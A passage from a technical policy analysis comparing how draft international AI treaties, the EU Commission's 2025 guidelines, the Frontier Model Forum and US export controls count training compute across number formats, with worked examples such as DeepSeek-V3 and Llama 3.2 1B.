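That is 6% above the cap. But a developer who used the 6ND rule, which leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, would report 0.84 × 10^24 operations, which is under the cap.

Conversion is the more sensible reading, because international courts normally interpret a treaty in light of its purpose, and a cap that exempted nearly all modern training would serve no purpose. But the text doesn't mention conversion or give any ratios for it, so a government that wanted to shield its developers could defend the literal reading.

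Converting operations to single precision also loosens the cap as number formats shrink. A limit of 10^24 single-precision operations allows 4 × 10^24 operations in FP8 and 8 × 10^24 in FP4. Miotti expects the threshold to fall, and his Article III provides for a yearly review because better algorithms will make dangerous systems possible with less computation. Under the conversion reading, the parties would have to lower the threshold faster to offset the change of format.

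### Aguirre: 16-bit operations

A footnote to *Key aspects of how modern general AI systems are made*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay, describes a FLOP as an addition or multiplication of numbers "with some precision". Aguirre notes that a chip's speed can vary about tenfold with that precision and with the chip's design. He writes that counting logic-gate operations would be more fundamental, but that chip makers don't publish those figures. He therefore standardises on 16-bit operations and leaves the conversion factors to be established.

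A 16-bit unit fits the models of that period well. Aguirre cites an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 16-bit operations. This figure needs no conversion and is a fiftieth of his cap. Under Miotti's definition, the same run would count as about 10^25 operations if the 16-bit operations were converted, and possibly as almost none if they were not.

For other formats, the count depends on the missing factors. These could be based on bit length, which is simplest, or on circuit size, which is closest to the gate count Aguirre calls fundamental. The number of gates in a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the significand's length. FP32 has a 24-bit significand and FP16 an 11-bit one, so by circuit size an FP32 multiplication counts as 24² / 11² ≈ 4.8 FP16 multiplications. An FP8 multiplication (variant E4M3) counts as 4² / 11² ≈ 0.13, and an FP4 multiplication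 as 2² / 11² ≈ 0.03.

| Basis for conversion | One FP32 operation | One FP8 operation | One FP4 operation | FP4 operations allowed under a 10^27 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 × 10^27 |
| Bit length | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 × 10^27 |
| Multiplier size | 4.8 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 3 × 10^28 |

The last row exaggerates the differences because it ignores the circuits for exponents and additions. It also has the awkward result that a BF16 operation, with only 8 significant bits, counts as about half an FP16 operation, although both formats are 16 bits long. "A 16-bit operation" is a single unit only if the conversion is based on bit length or counts all operations equally.

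Peak speed is a third possible basis, but the ratio between formats varies by chip. The FP16 peak of Nvidia's A100 is 16 times its peak for true 32-bit arithmetic, in which the chip doesn't round the inputs first. For AMD's MI210, the ratio is about four. An FP32 operation would therefore count as 16 FP16 operations on the A100 and about 4 on the MI210.

The same gap affects Aguirre's hardware rules. His *Appendixes* propose stricter verification for tightly connected clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s and define training compute as a total "in FLOP or other units". A cluster needs about 1,010 H100s to reach that speed in FP16, but about 505 if FP8 operations count in full. An operator with 700 chips therefore can't tell from the proposal whether the stricter rules apply.

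### MIRI: whichever is higher

Scher and colleagues' draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, as well as more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement. Developers need approval for training runs of 10^22 FLOP or more, and inspectors monitor those runs.

To count FLOP, an inspector works out two totals and keeps the higher one. The first is the number of operations in the format the developer used. The second is the number of "equivalent operations to the half-precision floating-point (FP16) format". Suppose four developers each perform 10^24 operations, each in a single format, and equivalence follows bit length:

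| Format | Total operations | FP16-equivalent operations | Counted total | Operations allowed under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^23 |
| FP16 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| FP8 | 10^24 | 5 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| FP4 | 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 10^24 |

The rule gives extra weight to high-precision operations but never reduces the weight of low-precision ones. For formats of 16 bits or fewer, it counts all operations equally, a method the European Commission also uses. As an example, the drafters put DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the unweighted count with active parameters. Counting its FP8 operations as halves would have given about 2 × 10^24.

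Scher and colleagues give no reason for the surcharge in their commentary on the definitions. The surcharge might discourage developers from packing several narrow calculations into one wide operation to lower their count. It adds little to the counts of ordinary developers, since they use FP32 for only a small part of their training.

The draft does not define "equivalent", but under its rule the omission matters only for formats wider than FP16. An FP8 or FP4 operation is worth less than one FP16 operation by bit length, multiplier size or speed on current chips, so the plain total is always higher than the converted one and the conversion factor has no effect. One FP32 operation, however, could count as anything from 1 to 16 FP16 operations on the bases above, so the cap would allow anywhere from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 FP32 operations. The A100 also has a setting that rounds 32-bit inputs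 to 19 bits before multiplying. Each of these operations could count as 2 FP16 operations by stored width or 1.19 by the width the chip multiplies.

A run in mixed formats exposes another gap, because the draft does not specify whether to compare the two totals once for the whole run or separately for each operation. Suppose everything outside DeepSeek-V3's FP8 products had been FP32:

- For the whole run, the FP16-equivalent total is 213.5 / 2 + 36.9 × 2 = 180.6 GFLOP per token. The plain total of 250.4 is higher, so there is no surcharge.
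- Operation by operation, the FP8 products count in full and the FP32 ones count double, which gives 213.5 + 73.8 = 287.3 GFLOP per token, or 15% more.

Comparing the totals once is easier, and it would let a developer offset the extra weight given to FP32 operations with the reduced weight for FP8 operations that the rule otherwise disallows.

Here is how DeepSeek-V3 fares under each proposal, assuming bit-length conversion and 16-bit formats outside the FP8 products, except in the first row, which assumes FP32 there:

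| Definition | DeepSeek-V3's total | Share of the proposed cap |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, counting only operations with 32-bit inputs | At most 5.5 × 10^23 | At most 55% |
| Miotti, converted to 32-bit equivalents | 1.06 × 10^24 | 106% |
| Aguirre, converted to 16-bit equivalents | 2.1 × 10^24 | 0.2% |
| Scher and colleagues, whichever is higher | 3.7 × 10^24 | 370% |

Miotti's and MIRI's drafts both set the cap at 10^24 operations. If operations under Miotti's cap are converted to account for number format, MIRI's cap is four times as strict for a run wholly in FP8 and eight times as strict for one wholly in FP4.

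### The limit on unmonitored chips

A cap on training is hard to enforce if anyone can own a large cluster in private, so MIRI's draft also limits hardware. Any group of connected or co-located chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must be in a monitored facility. The unit is the H100-equivalent, which Scher and colleagues define as 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s in FP16 or a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,824. TPP, a measure from American export controls, multiplies a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the inputs:

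989 × 16 = 15,824 for one H100

15,824 × 16 = 253,184 for sixteen

An earlier version of the text rounded the H100's speed up to 990 trillion FLOP/s, which gives a limit of 253,440. The number 15,824 also appears in the draft as the combined speed of 16 H100s in trillions of FLOP/s, because the number of chips and the number of bits both happen to be 16.

The chip limit is bit-weighted, while the training cap counts narrow operations in full. On a chip that doubles its speed each time the format halves, TPP stays the same: 989 × 16, 1,978 × 8 and 3,956 × 4 are all 15,824. But the number of counted operations per second doubles each time. At 40% utilisation, an unmonitored cluster right at the limit would reach the three training thresholds in these times:

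| Format | Peak speed of the cluster | Time to 10^22 | Time to 10^23 | Time to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| FP8 | 3.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 9 days | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| FP4 | 6.3 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 5 days | 6.5 weeks | 1.25 years |

For example, the FP16 figure in the last column is 10^24 / (1.58 × 10^16 × 0.4) = 1.58 × 10^8 seconds, or five years.

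H100s have no fast FP4 mode, so the bottom row applies to newer chips. NVIDIA's B200 performs 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit formats, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. It performs four times as many in FP4. Seven B200s have a TPP of 252,000, just under the limit. In FP4 they would reach 10^24 operations in about 15 months.

The ban on large further training runs is the easiest to evade this way. In FP4, an unmonitored cluster could train an existing open-weight model for another 10^23 operations in six and a half weeks, an ordinary length for a project. Five years of secret training is impractical for most purposes, since the chips and methods would be out of date before it ended.

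Drafters could close the gap by measuring a cluster at its highest speed in any format it supports. If the limit were 3.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, the FP8 speed of 16 H100s, an owner could keep only three B200s outside monitoring instead of seven. But this rule would also catch chips whose FP4 mode is of little use for training.

The definition of an H100-equivalent is also ambiguous. The draft joins FP16 speed and TPP with "or", without specifying which takes priority or which format to use for TPP. The two measures agree for an H100 but may differ for other chips. A hypothetical chip that performs 500 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 4,000 trillion in FP4 would be half an H100-equivalent by FP16 speed, so an owner could keep 31 of them. By its FP4 performance, it would have a TPP of 16,000, slightly more than an H100, and the owner could keep only 15. At 40% utilisation in FP4, the 31-chip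 cluster would reach 10^24 operations in under eight months.

In a revision of the draft, Scher and colleagues added a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the amount in 16 H100s, to make it harder to spread illegal training over many small clusters. This can be the tighter limit. NVIDIA's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 141 GB of memory instead of 80, so no one could keep more than nine unmonitored. Narrower number formats loosen the memory limit too, because 1,280 GB holds 640 billion parameters at 16 bits each but 2.56 trillion at 4 bits, before counting the other data that training needs.

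### Whether 16 H100s reach 10^22 in a week

Scher and colleagues write that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations. Their more exact figure is 7.3 days, or 631,000 seconds. At their full FP16 speed, the chips would perform

16 × 989 × 10^12 × 631,000 = 1.0 × 10^22

The claim therefore requires 100% utilisation in FP16, which no real run achieves. In FP8 it requires 50%, which the drafters state as their assumption and call "realistic but optimistic". On the same assumption, they calculate that 10^24 operations would take two years.

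DeepSeek's published speed supports the second half of that description better than the first. Its H800s averaged 19% of their FP8 peak. At that rate, 16 chips would take 19 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. A cluster of 16 should achieve somewhat higher utilisation, because it loses less time to communication than DeepSeek's 2,048 chips did. Since the limit is meant to prevent secret training, it is prudent to assume that a violator would train quickly. For the same reason, the drafters should use FP4 for chips that support it, which would halve their two-year figure to one year.

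The choice of format also affects their cost estimates. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the price of a run at the 10^24 cap at around a million dollars. Scher and colleagues base their cost figures on rented B200s in FP8 at 50% utilisation, so the run takes

10^24 / (4.5 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 3,600) = 123,000 chip-hours

At the same utilisation and hourly price, the run would cost about two million dollars in BF16 and half a million in FP4, although the counted total is 10^24 operations in all three cases. If operations count equally in every format, the number needed to reach the cap stays fixed as formats shrink, but the money and time needed still fall.

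### What the drafters have left open

In their commentary, Scher and colleagues justify a cap on operations partly by saying that operations are "relatively easy to define and measure". MIRI's separate explanation of the thresholds is more cautious, citing "technical ambiguities in FLOP accounting" and the need for more work on defining the thresholds and putting the count into practice. The second assessment is closer to the truth. For measuring chips, the draft counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations and excludes sparsity speed-ups, but its definition of training FLOP covers neither point. That definition refers to "the number of mathematical operations done", which suggests a count of what the chips execute, including recomputation. A developer could still argue for the smaller number that the model requires.

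MIRI's draft would let a technical body fix such gaps by changing technical definitions without renegotiating the whole agreement, though the United States or China could veto the changes. In an emergency, the head of that body can also change the FLOP thresholds immediately, for thirty days. This makes an imperfect first definition less dangerous if both countries agree on the correction. They may disagree if one has more chips that are fast in FP4.

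The 2026 versions do not change the counting rule. The revised draft has the same whichever-is-higher wording, and MIRI's *Summary* from May repeats the three training thresholds and the 16-chip limit. The conference paper that Scher and colleagues published in July has the same thresholds and chip limit. A related version, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same counting rule in *Article II* and the same training limits in *Article IV*, but uses the older chip limit of 253,440 TPP.

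Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, including Aguirre's and MIRI's, with thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. They mention total FLOP, FLOP/s and TPP as possible units but don't choose between them, because they are asking whether inspectors could enforce a limit at all. Only two of the proposals, both with Scher as first author, restrict the speed or numerical precision of chips. Such a restriction could stop a monitored cluster from using FP4, but it wouldn't apply to small, unmonitored clusters, where the mismatch between the two units matters.

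The unit matters much less for large hidden facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and may miss smaller ones. At 50% utilisation, a 10-megawatt cluster would reach 10^24 operations in 2.3 days in FP16 and 1.2 days in FP8. In either format, inspectors would have to find the cluster before the run began.

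## The European Commission's counting rules of 2025

Unlike the three draft treaties, the European Union's AI Act is already law. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and it requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose and so falls under these rules. The Act hardly explains how to count operations, but an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) does. The annex is probably the most detailed official counting rule anywhere.

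The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind developers. They have mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The counting rules seem not to have changed since they were published. The Commission's page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists only the version of 18 July 2025. A law firm's update from 30 July 2026, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), still gives the 10^23 threshold. It dates the guidelines inconsistently, to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, and neither date matches the Commission's page, so they are not evidence of a revision. Experts and EU governments had urged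 the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

### What the annex counts

The European Commission counts all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision", so DeepSeek-V3's FP8 multiplications count in full. The number format matters only in a hardware count, where it determines the chip's peak speed.

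Under the annex, recomputation "need not be included", so developers may count it or leave it out. Counting full recomputation raises the total by a third. The annex doesn't mention padding or work lost in a crash, but its general principle is to count computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, which suggests leaving both out.

Developers can choose between the hardware count and the model count. In a hardware count, if the number of chips changes during the run, they calculate each period separately and add the results. In a model count, they multiply the number of passes through the model by the operations in one full pass, forward and backward. For "some dense" large language models, the Commission allows the 6ND rule, with P in place of N:

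total ≈ 6 × P × D

The 6 implies that a multiply-accumulate is two operations, a point the annex never states.

One of the worked examples also shows that repeated data counts each time the model trains on it. Model G has 2.6 billion parameters and went through 61 billion tokens 164 times. The Commission counts this as 10 trillion training tokens, which gives a total of about 1.5 × 10^23 operations. Counting only the distinct tokens would have made the total 164 times smaller.

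The Commission gives no formula for mixture-of-experts models, so their developers must use the general rule, which counts the operations in each pass and therefore only the active parameters. But the only ready-made formula defines P as the total number of parameters. For DeepSeek-V3, it would give the erroneous total of 6.0 × 10^25 operations, six times the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission could have adopted the active-parameter rule with one sentence in the annex, taking it from the study that Heim and his co-authors wrote for its Joint Research Centre.

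The restriction to "large" models appears to contain a mistake. A footnote defines a model as large if it has many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. For a context of 131,072 tokens, a twelfth is about 10,900, and every language model in practical use has far more parameters than that. The 2020 scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which the annex cites for the formula, compares this twelfth with the model's width instead. Few models are wider than 10,900, so by that test most would need a fuller count at this context length. The footnote lets developers use the simple formula on very long documents, where attention can double the real total.

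### The 30% margin

A developer's estimate must be accurate, in the developer's own best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. If the developer reports R operations, the real total may lie anywhere between 0.7R and 1.3R. A developer whose run took T operations can report anything from 0.77T (T / 1.3) to 1.43T (T / 0.7), so two developers could train identical models and report totals that differ by a factor of almost 1.9.

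The margin allows some crude formulas. Heim and his co-authors describe models in which developers freeze most of the parameters and train the rest. A frozen parameter takes four operations per token instead of six, because the backward pass still sends errors through it but doesn't compute a correction for it. For a model with 10 billion parameters, of which one billion are trainable, this gives 6 × 1 + 4 × 9 = 42 GFLOP per token. The simple formula, which counts six operations for every parameter, gives 60 GFLOP. That overstates the total by 18 GFLOP, or exactly 30% of the reported figure.

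Near a threshold, the error margin can decide whether a run is reported as exceeding it. A developer could report a run of 1.3 × 10^25 operations as 10^25, which does not exceed the threshold. The developer would have to believe the lower figure, and the Commission expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. Still, an inspector would find it hard to prove that a developer whose estimate was 25% too low had not used its best judgement.

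This may be acceptable for a threshold that only triggers extra duties. Under a hard cap, drafters could keep the tolerance but apply the limit to the top of the uncertainty range. With a cap of 10^24 and an uncertainty of 30%, a developer could report at most 10^24 / 1.3 = 7.7 × 10^23. A developer who could show an uncertainty of 5% could report up to 9.5 × 10^23, which gives developers a good reason to measure carefully.

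### Model H

The annex works through eight models of roughly one billion parameters to justify the 10^23 line. It doesn't name them. For six of them the Commission used the simple formula, and for the other two, Models B and H, it used the hardware count. Model H is a language model with one billion parameters that trained for 370,000 hours on H100 chips with 80 GB of memory. The Commission assumed a utilisation of 50%:

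370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 = 6.6 × 10^23

The annex rounds this down to 6.5 × 10^23.

Model H is almost certainly Llama 3.2 1B. The model card, Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, gives the same 370,000 hours on the same type of chip. It also gives the two numbers needed for a model count, 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion tokens:

6 × 1.23 × 10^9 × 9 × 10^12 = 6.6 × 10^22

This is a tenth of the annex's figure and on the other side of the 10^23 line.

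| Method | Total | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware count, chips at full speed | 1.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Hardware count, 50% utilisation | 6.6 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Hardware count, 20% utilisation | 2.6 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Model count with attention | 8.1 × 10^22 | No |
| Model count, simple formula | 6.6 × 10^22 | No |

The fourth row assumes a context of 8,192 tokens. The model has 16 layers and a width of 2,048, so attention's comparisons add 6 × 8,192 × 2,048 × 16 = 1.6 GFLOP per token to the other 7.4 GFLOP, an increase of 22%.

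The annex's total would be right only if the model had trained on about 89 trillion tokens, so the model count is a much better estimate of the arithmetic used in training. But someone who knew only the chip-hours would have put the model above the threshold at any normal utilisation.

The choice of method would not have mattered under the Commission's first proposal, because both totals exceed the consultation draft's threshold of 10^22 (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). The Commission raised the threshold to 10^23 after removing from its examples the models that academics and non-profits had trained purely for research. Correcting Model H would not undermine the new threshold, because the median of the eight examples only falls from 1.6 × 10^23 to 1.4 × 10^23.

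### Possible explanations for the gap

Dividing the model count by the chips' full capacity gives an MFU of 5%. Heim and his co-authors put the usual range for language models at 20 to 60%. Low utilisation could explain the whole gap, but only if the run was remarkably wasteful for a company with Meta's experience.

Another candidate is the work of teacher models. Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) describes how its engineers trained the small model to imitate two larger ones, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The larger models process the training text and score every possible next token, and the small model learns from these scores, called logits. For forward passes over all 9 trillion tokens, the teachers would have needed

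2 × (8 + 70) × 10^9 × 9 × 10^12 = 1.4 × 10^24

That is more than the chips could have done in 370,000 hours at their 16-bit peak. The model card separately lists 86,000 hours for generating logits for all the Llama 3.2 text models. If those hours cover all the teachers' work, that work can't be included in the 370,000 hours. Attributing all 86,000 hours to the 1B model, at 50% utilisation, would add 1.5 × 10^23 operations. The total would then exceed the 10^23 threshold but still be only a third of the annex's figure.

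The small model also inherited training from a larger one. Meta made it by cutting parts out of Llama 3.1 8B and then training what was left. The larger model had been trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 = 7.2 × 10^23 operations. Adding the small model's own training gives 7.9 × 10^23. This is close to the annex's total only by coincidence, because the Commission multiplied only the 370,000 hours, which don't include the larger model's training. The Commission's guidelines do add inherited training when a developer checks a model against the systemic-risk threshold. For smaller models they count only computation "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model", and it is debatable whether that includes the training of an earlier model from which the smaller one was made.

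Meta's figures for the 3B version may help explain the missing hours. That model has 3.21 billion parameters and took 460,000 hours to train on up to the same 9 trillion tokens. Its extra 1.98 billion parameters needed 1.07 × 10^23 more operations, and the chips could have performed 3.2 × 10^23 in the extra 90,000 hours. They therefore reached 33% of peak on the additional work, which is normal. At that rate, the 1B model would have needed only 56,000 hours.

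Each model seems to have used the other 314,000 hours regardless of its size. Chips may have been idle while waiting for data, including the teachers' stored scores, or Meta may have counted some of the teachers' work as training time after all. The hours may also include later fine-tuning, in which the model generated many answers and Meta trained it on the best ones. Two models are too few to settle this, but an inspector could do so by asking for the number of tokens processed per second and a breakdown of the hours.

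The Commission's other hardware example is also sensitive to the assumed utilisation. Model B, an image generator, took 200,000 hours on A100 chips, for which the annex assumes a peak of 300 × 10^12 FLOP/s and again 50% utilisation. That gives 1.08 × 10^23 operations. At any utilisation below 46%, Model B would fall under the 10^23 threshold.

### What "GPU utilisation" means

The annex defines the last term of the hardware count only as the "average percentage of GPU utilisation achieved". That could mean MFU, HFU or the busy share that NVIDIA's monitoring software displays. If Model H's busy share was 90%, a developer who followed the annex literally would report 1.2 × 10^24 operations, eighteen times the model count.

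The formula only works if utilisation is measured as a share of peak throughput. MFU and HFU are both measured this way, but MFU fits the annex better because HFU includes recomputation, which the Commission lets developers leave out. Adding a sentence that defines utilisation as MFU would remove the ambiguity.

That definition would make both methods depend on the same figure, because developers calculate MFU from the model count's operations per token. If they then multiply MFU by the chips' capacity, the peak throughput and the running time cancel out, leaving operations per token times tokens. The two methods disagreed about Model H because the Commission assumed a utilisation. With a measured MFU covering all 370,000 hours, they would have agreed almost automatically, and their agreement would not have shown whether the operations per token were right.

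An independent check needs a utilisation figure that isn't derived from the model's architecture, such as one from the chip's counters of arithmetic instructions. Otherwise, the chip-hours mainly give an upper bound on the number of operations.

### How far the two methods usually differ

Model H is an extreme case. Heim and his co-authors compared both methods on 23 models from a database kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation. The two totals differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a twofold gap is not unusual. These models may be easier to count than most, because their developers had published enough detail for both methods. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that papers often don't report such figures straightforwardly, so the organisation's staff have to estimate them.

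The average gap is so close to the Commission's margin that the figure a developer chooses to report can decide whether the error is covered. If one method gives 1.0 × 10^25 operations and the other 1.4 × 10^25, a developer who reports the higher figure is covered even if the lower one is true, because the error is 29% of the reported figure. Reporting the lower figure when the higher one is true gives an error of 40%, which exceeds the margin.

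Heim and his co-authors proposed that developers report both totals and that the regulator use their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If the lower total is a and the higher one is 1.4a, the mean is

√(a × 1.4a) = 1.18a

The geometric mean is then within about 18% of either total. The study's annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, apparently by oversight. The choice hardly matters at a gap of 1.4, where the harmonic mean is 1.17a and the geometric mean is 1.18a, but it does matter at larger gaps. For Model H, the geometric mean is 2.1 × 10^23 and the harmonic mean is 1.2 × 10^23.

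Both means put Model H above the line, although the better-supported total is below it. Averaging helps when both methods are slightly off, but works poorly when one of them is badly wrong. The study suggests treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a developer has broken the rules. Model H's gap is just below that, at 9.9. The study also cites earlier work in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of two, so a regulator could reasonably start asking questions at a gap of two or three.

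If a regulator wants only one method, the study recommends the hardware count. It is simple, works for any training technique, and doesn't require developers to disclose the model's design or the size of its dataset. A cloud company could also confirm the number of chips and the hours. The records can be unwieldy, because some piece of hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips, so the study suggests accepting averages instead of a log for every chip. The method is more helpful for finding developers who should have reported a run than for deciding whether a run stayed under a cap, because the answer to the second question depends heavily on utilisation.

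Mixed number formats add a further difficulty. Suppose the same chips train a model in FP16 while another program on them runs a finished model in FP8. Utilisation figures don't show which program did how much of the work. For such cases, Heim and his co-authors advise using the peak for the smallest format. A thousand H100s working for 30 days at a recorded 40% utilisation would then count as

1,000 × 2.592 × 10^6 × 1,979 × 10^12 × 0.4 = 2.1 × 10^24

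At the FP16 peak, the total would be 1.0 × 10^24. According to the study, its rule may overestimate. On chips with a fast FP4 mode, the overestimate could be fourfold. Under a cap, developers would probably respond by keeping such jobs on separate chips, which would make the records easier to read. Where formats alternate over time, the study recommends using the peak for the format in use during each phase.

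The Commission adopted neither the double reporting nor the advice on formats. Its annex averages the peaks of different types of chip but doesn't mention that one chip has a different peak for each number format.

### The Frontier Model Forum's principles

Much of the Commission's approach resembles an earlier proposal by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The Forum set out its principles in *Measuring Training Compute* (2024), and Heim and his co-authors built their own guidance on them.

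| | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | All operations equal, including integer ones | All operations equal, whatever the floating-point precision |
| Recomputation | Developers should leave it out | Developers may leave it out |
| Discarded experiments | Developers should leave them out | Developers may leave them out if they contributed only lessons for people |
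| Method | Either, with the formula often preferable | Either |
| Hardware count | Chip-days × peak throughput | Chips × time × peak throughput × utilisation |
| Tolerance | Approximations that change the total by less than 5% | 30% of the reported total |

The biggest practical difference is the tolerance. The Forum's 5% covers all approximations together, such as ignoring the router in a mixture-of-experts model. In DeepSeek-V3, the router accounts for 0.3% of the operations, so the developers could ignore it under either rule. Attention's comparisons account for 12%, so the developers could ignore them under the Commission's rule but not the Forum's.

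The Forum's hardware count is cruder because it has no utilisation term. For Model H it gives 1.3 × 10^24, twenty times the model count. The Forum suggests that companies might use the hardware count for a first screening and switch to the formula when precision matters. That is sensible, since a model that stays below a threshold even at full chip speed needs no further calculation.

The Forum would leave recomputation out of the count because it saves memory without making the model more capable. This also benefits the Forum's members by lowering their reported totals. The argument is sound if the aim is to track capability, but weaker if inspectors measure chip activity, which includes the repeated operations.

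Another argument for equal counting is that, according to the Frontier Model Forum, a model's capability depends mainly on the number of operations, even though the work behind each operation varies with precision. Heim and his co-authors say that, for the same number of operations, a model trained in FP32 performs only marginally better than one trained in FP16. If so, weighting by bit length would double the FP32 model's count even though the two models perform almost equally well.

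The Commission gives no reason for the rule. But it chose training compute partly because the total is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training examples, neither of which depends on the number format. Equal counting preserves this relationship, which bit-weighted counting would break, and spares developers from having to record the formats they used.

The capability argument depends on the comparisons behind it, and a comparison of FP32 with FP16 doesn't establish that a four-bit operation contributes as much to capability as a 16-bit one. Even Heim and his co-authors don't apply equal counting to one-bit networks, for which they suggest a coefficient much lower than 6.

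The Commission's text is narrower than the Forum's, most clearly on integer arithmetic. The Forum counts "any numerical operation", and Epoch AI likewise reports integer operations for older models that used them. The AI Act measures its threshold in floating-point operations, and the annex counts operations equally across precisions only for floating-point formats. A developer who trained partly in INT8 could therefore argue that those operations don't count towards the 10^25 threshold.

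## American export controls: weighting operations by bit length

The United States weights operations by bit length when it decides which AI chips companies may export, whereas the European Commission counts all floating-point operations equally. The US rules use Total Processing Performance (TPP), the same unit MIRI's draft treaty uses to limit unmonitored chips. TPP measures a chip's speed rather than the total operations used in training, but drafters could apply the same weighting to a training cap.

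### The formula

The current calculation dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the agency that runs export controls at the US Commerce Department. The bureau simplified the calculation after a commenter complained that only a few specialists could understand its first attempt, from October 2022. Entry 3A090 of the American control list gives the formula:

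TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

Exporters add up the results for all the processing units on a chip. The technical notes to the entry also settle several points that the treaty drafts leave open:

- A multiply-accumulate is two operations, as on datasheets.
- Integer operations count as well as floating-point ones.
- The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication, so the width of the running total doesn't matter.
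- If a chip supports several formats, its TPP is the highest value that any of them gives.
- For chips that can skip zeros, exporters use the speed for dense matrices, without the skipping.

An H100 performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second in FP16 and twice as many in FP8:

FP16: 2 × 495 × 16 = 990 × 16 = 15,840

FP8: 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The small difference is due to rounding. Using sparse figures causes a larger error. NVIDIA's datasheet also lists the H100's FP16 speed with sparsity as 1,979 trillion operations per second, and multiplying 1,979 by 16 gives 31,664, twice the correct TPP.

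### Earlier measures

American export controls already weighted operations by word length in the 1990s. Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP) multiplied a computer's speed by

1/3 + word length / 96

The weight was 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit ones. The constant term in the formula kept the weight of shorter numbers from falling very far.

Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) replaced it in 2006. APP counts only additions and multiplications of numbers with at least 64 bits, the usual length in scientific simulation. The total is multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors, which work on long rows of numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other processors. These factors build in a rough estimate of utilisation, the share of peak speed that real programs reach.

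The table shows the weight of one operation under each measure, relative to a 64-bit operation and leaving out APP's utilisation factors:

| Bit length | CTP | APP | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.0625 |

APP is still in use for ordinary processors, and Intel publishes APP values for its processors on a page it last reviewed in September 2026. But it is a poor guide to AI chips. Lemieux and Overton compare two chips from the time of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the rapid growth of deep learning. In 64-bit arithmetic, NVIDIA's GTX 580 performed 200 billion operations per second and a four-core Intel processor 120 billion. In the 32-bit arithmetic that AlexNet used, the figures were 1,600 billion and 240 billion. A measure based on 64-bit speed would have missed most of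 the GPU's advantage. The H800, which was used to train DeepSeek-V3, would also score well below an H100 on such a measure, although the two are equally fast in the formats used for AI.

### The thresholds in late 2026

The 2022 controls covered only chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. NVIDIA then designed chips for China with slower links. The bureau dropped the link-speed test in 2023, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials expected the new rule to capture two of NVIDIA's chips for China, the A800 and H800.

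The new rule added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The bureau wanted to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*.

| Threshold | Applies to | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | One chip | Exporters need a licence for many countries |
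| TPP of 1,600 or more, with a performance density of 5.92 or more | One chip | The same |
| TPP below 21,000, with memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | One chip, exported from the US to China or Macau | The bureau reviews applications case by case instead of presuming denial |
| More than 12,000,000 TPP in total | Computing capacity that a data centre provides to companies based in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo | Exporters need a licence to supply the chips |

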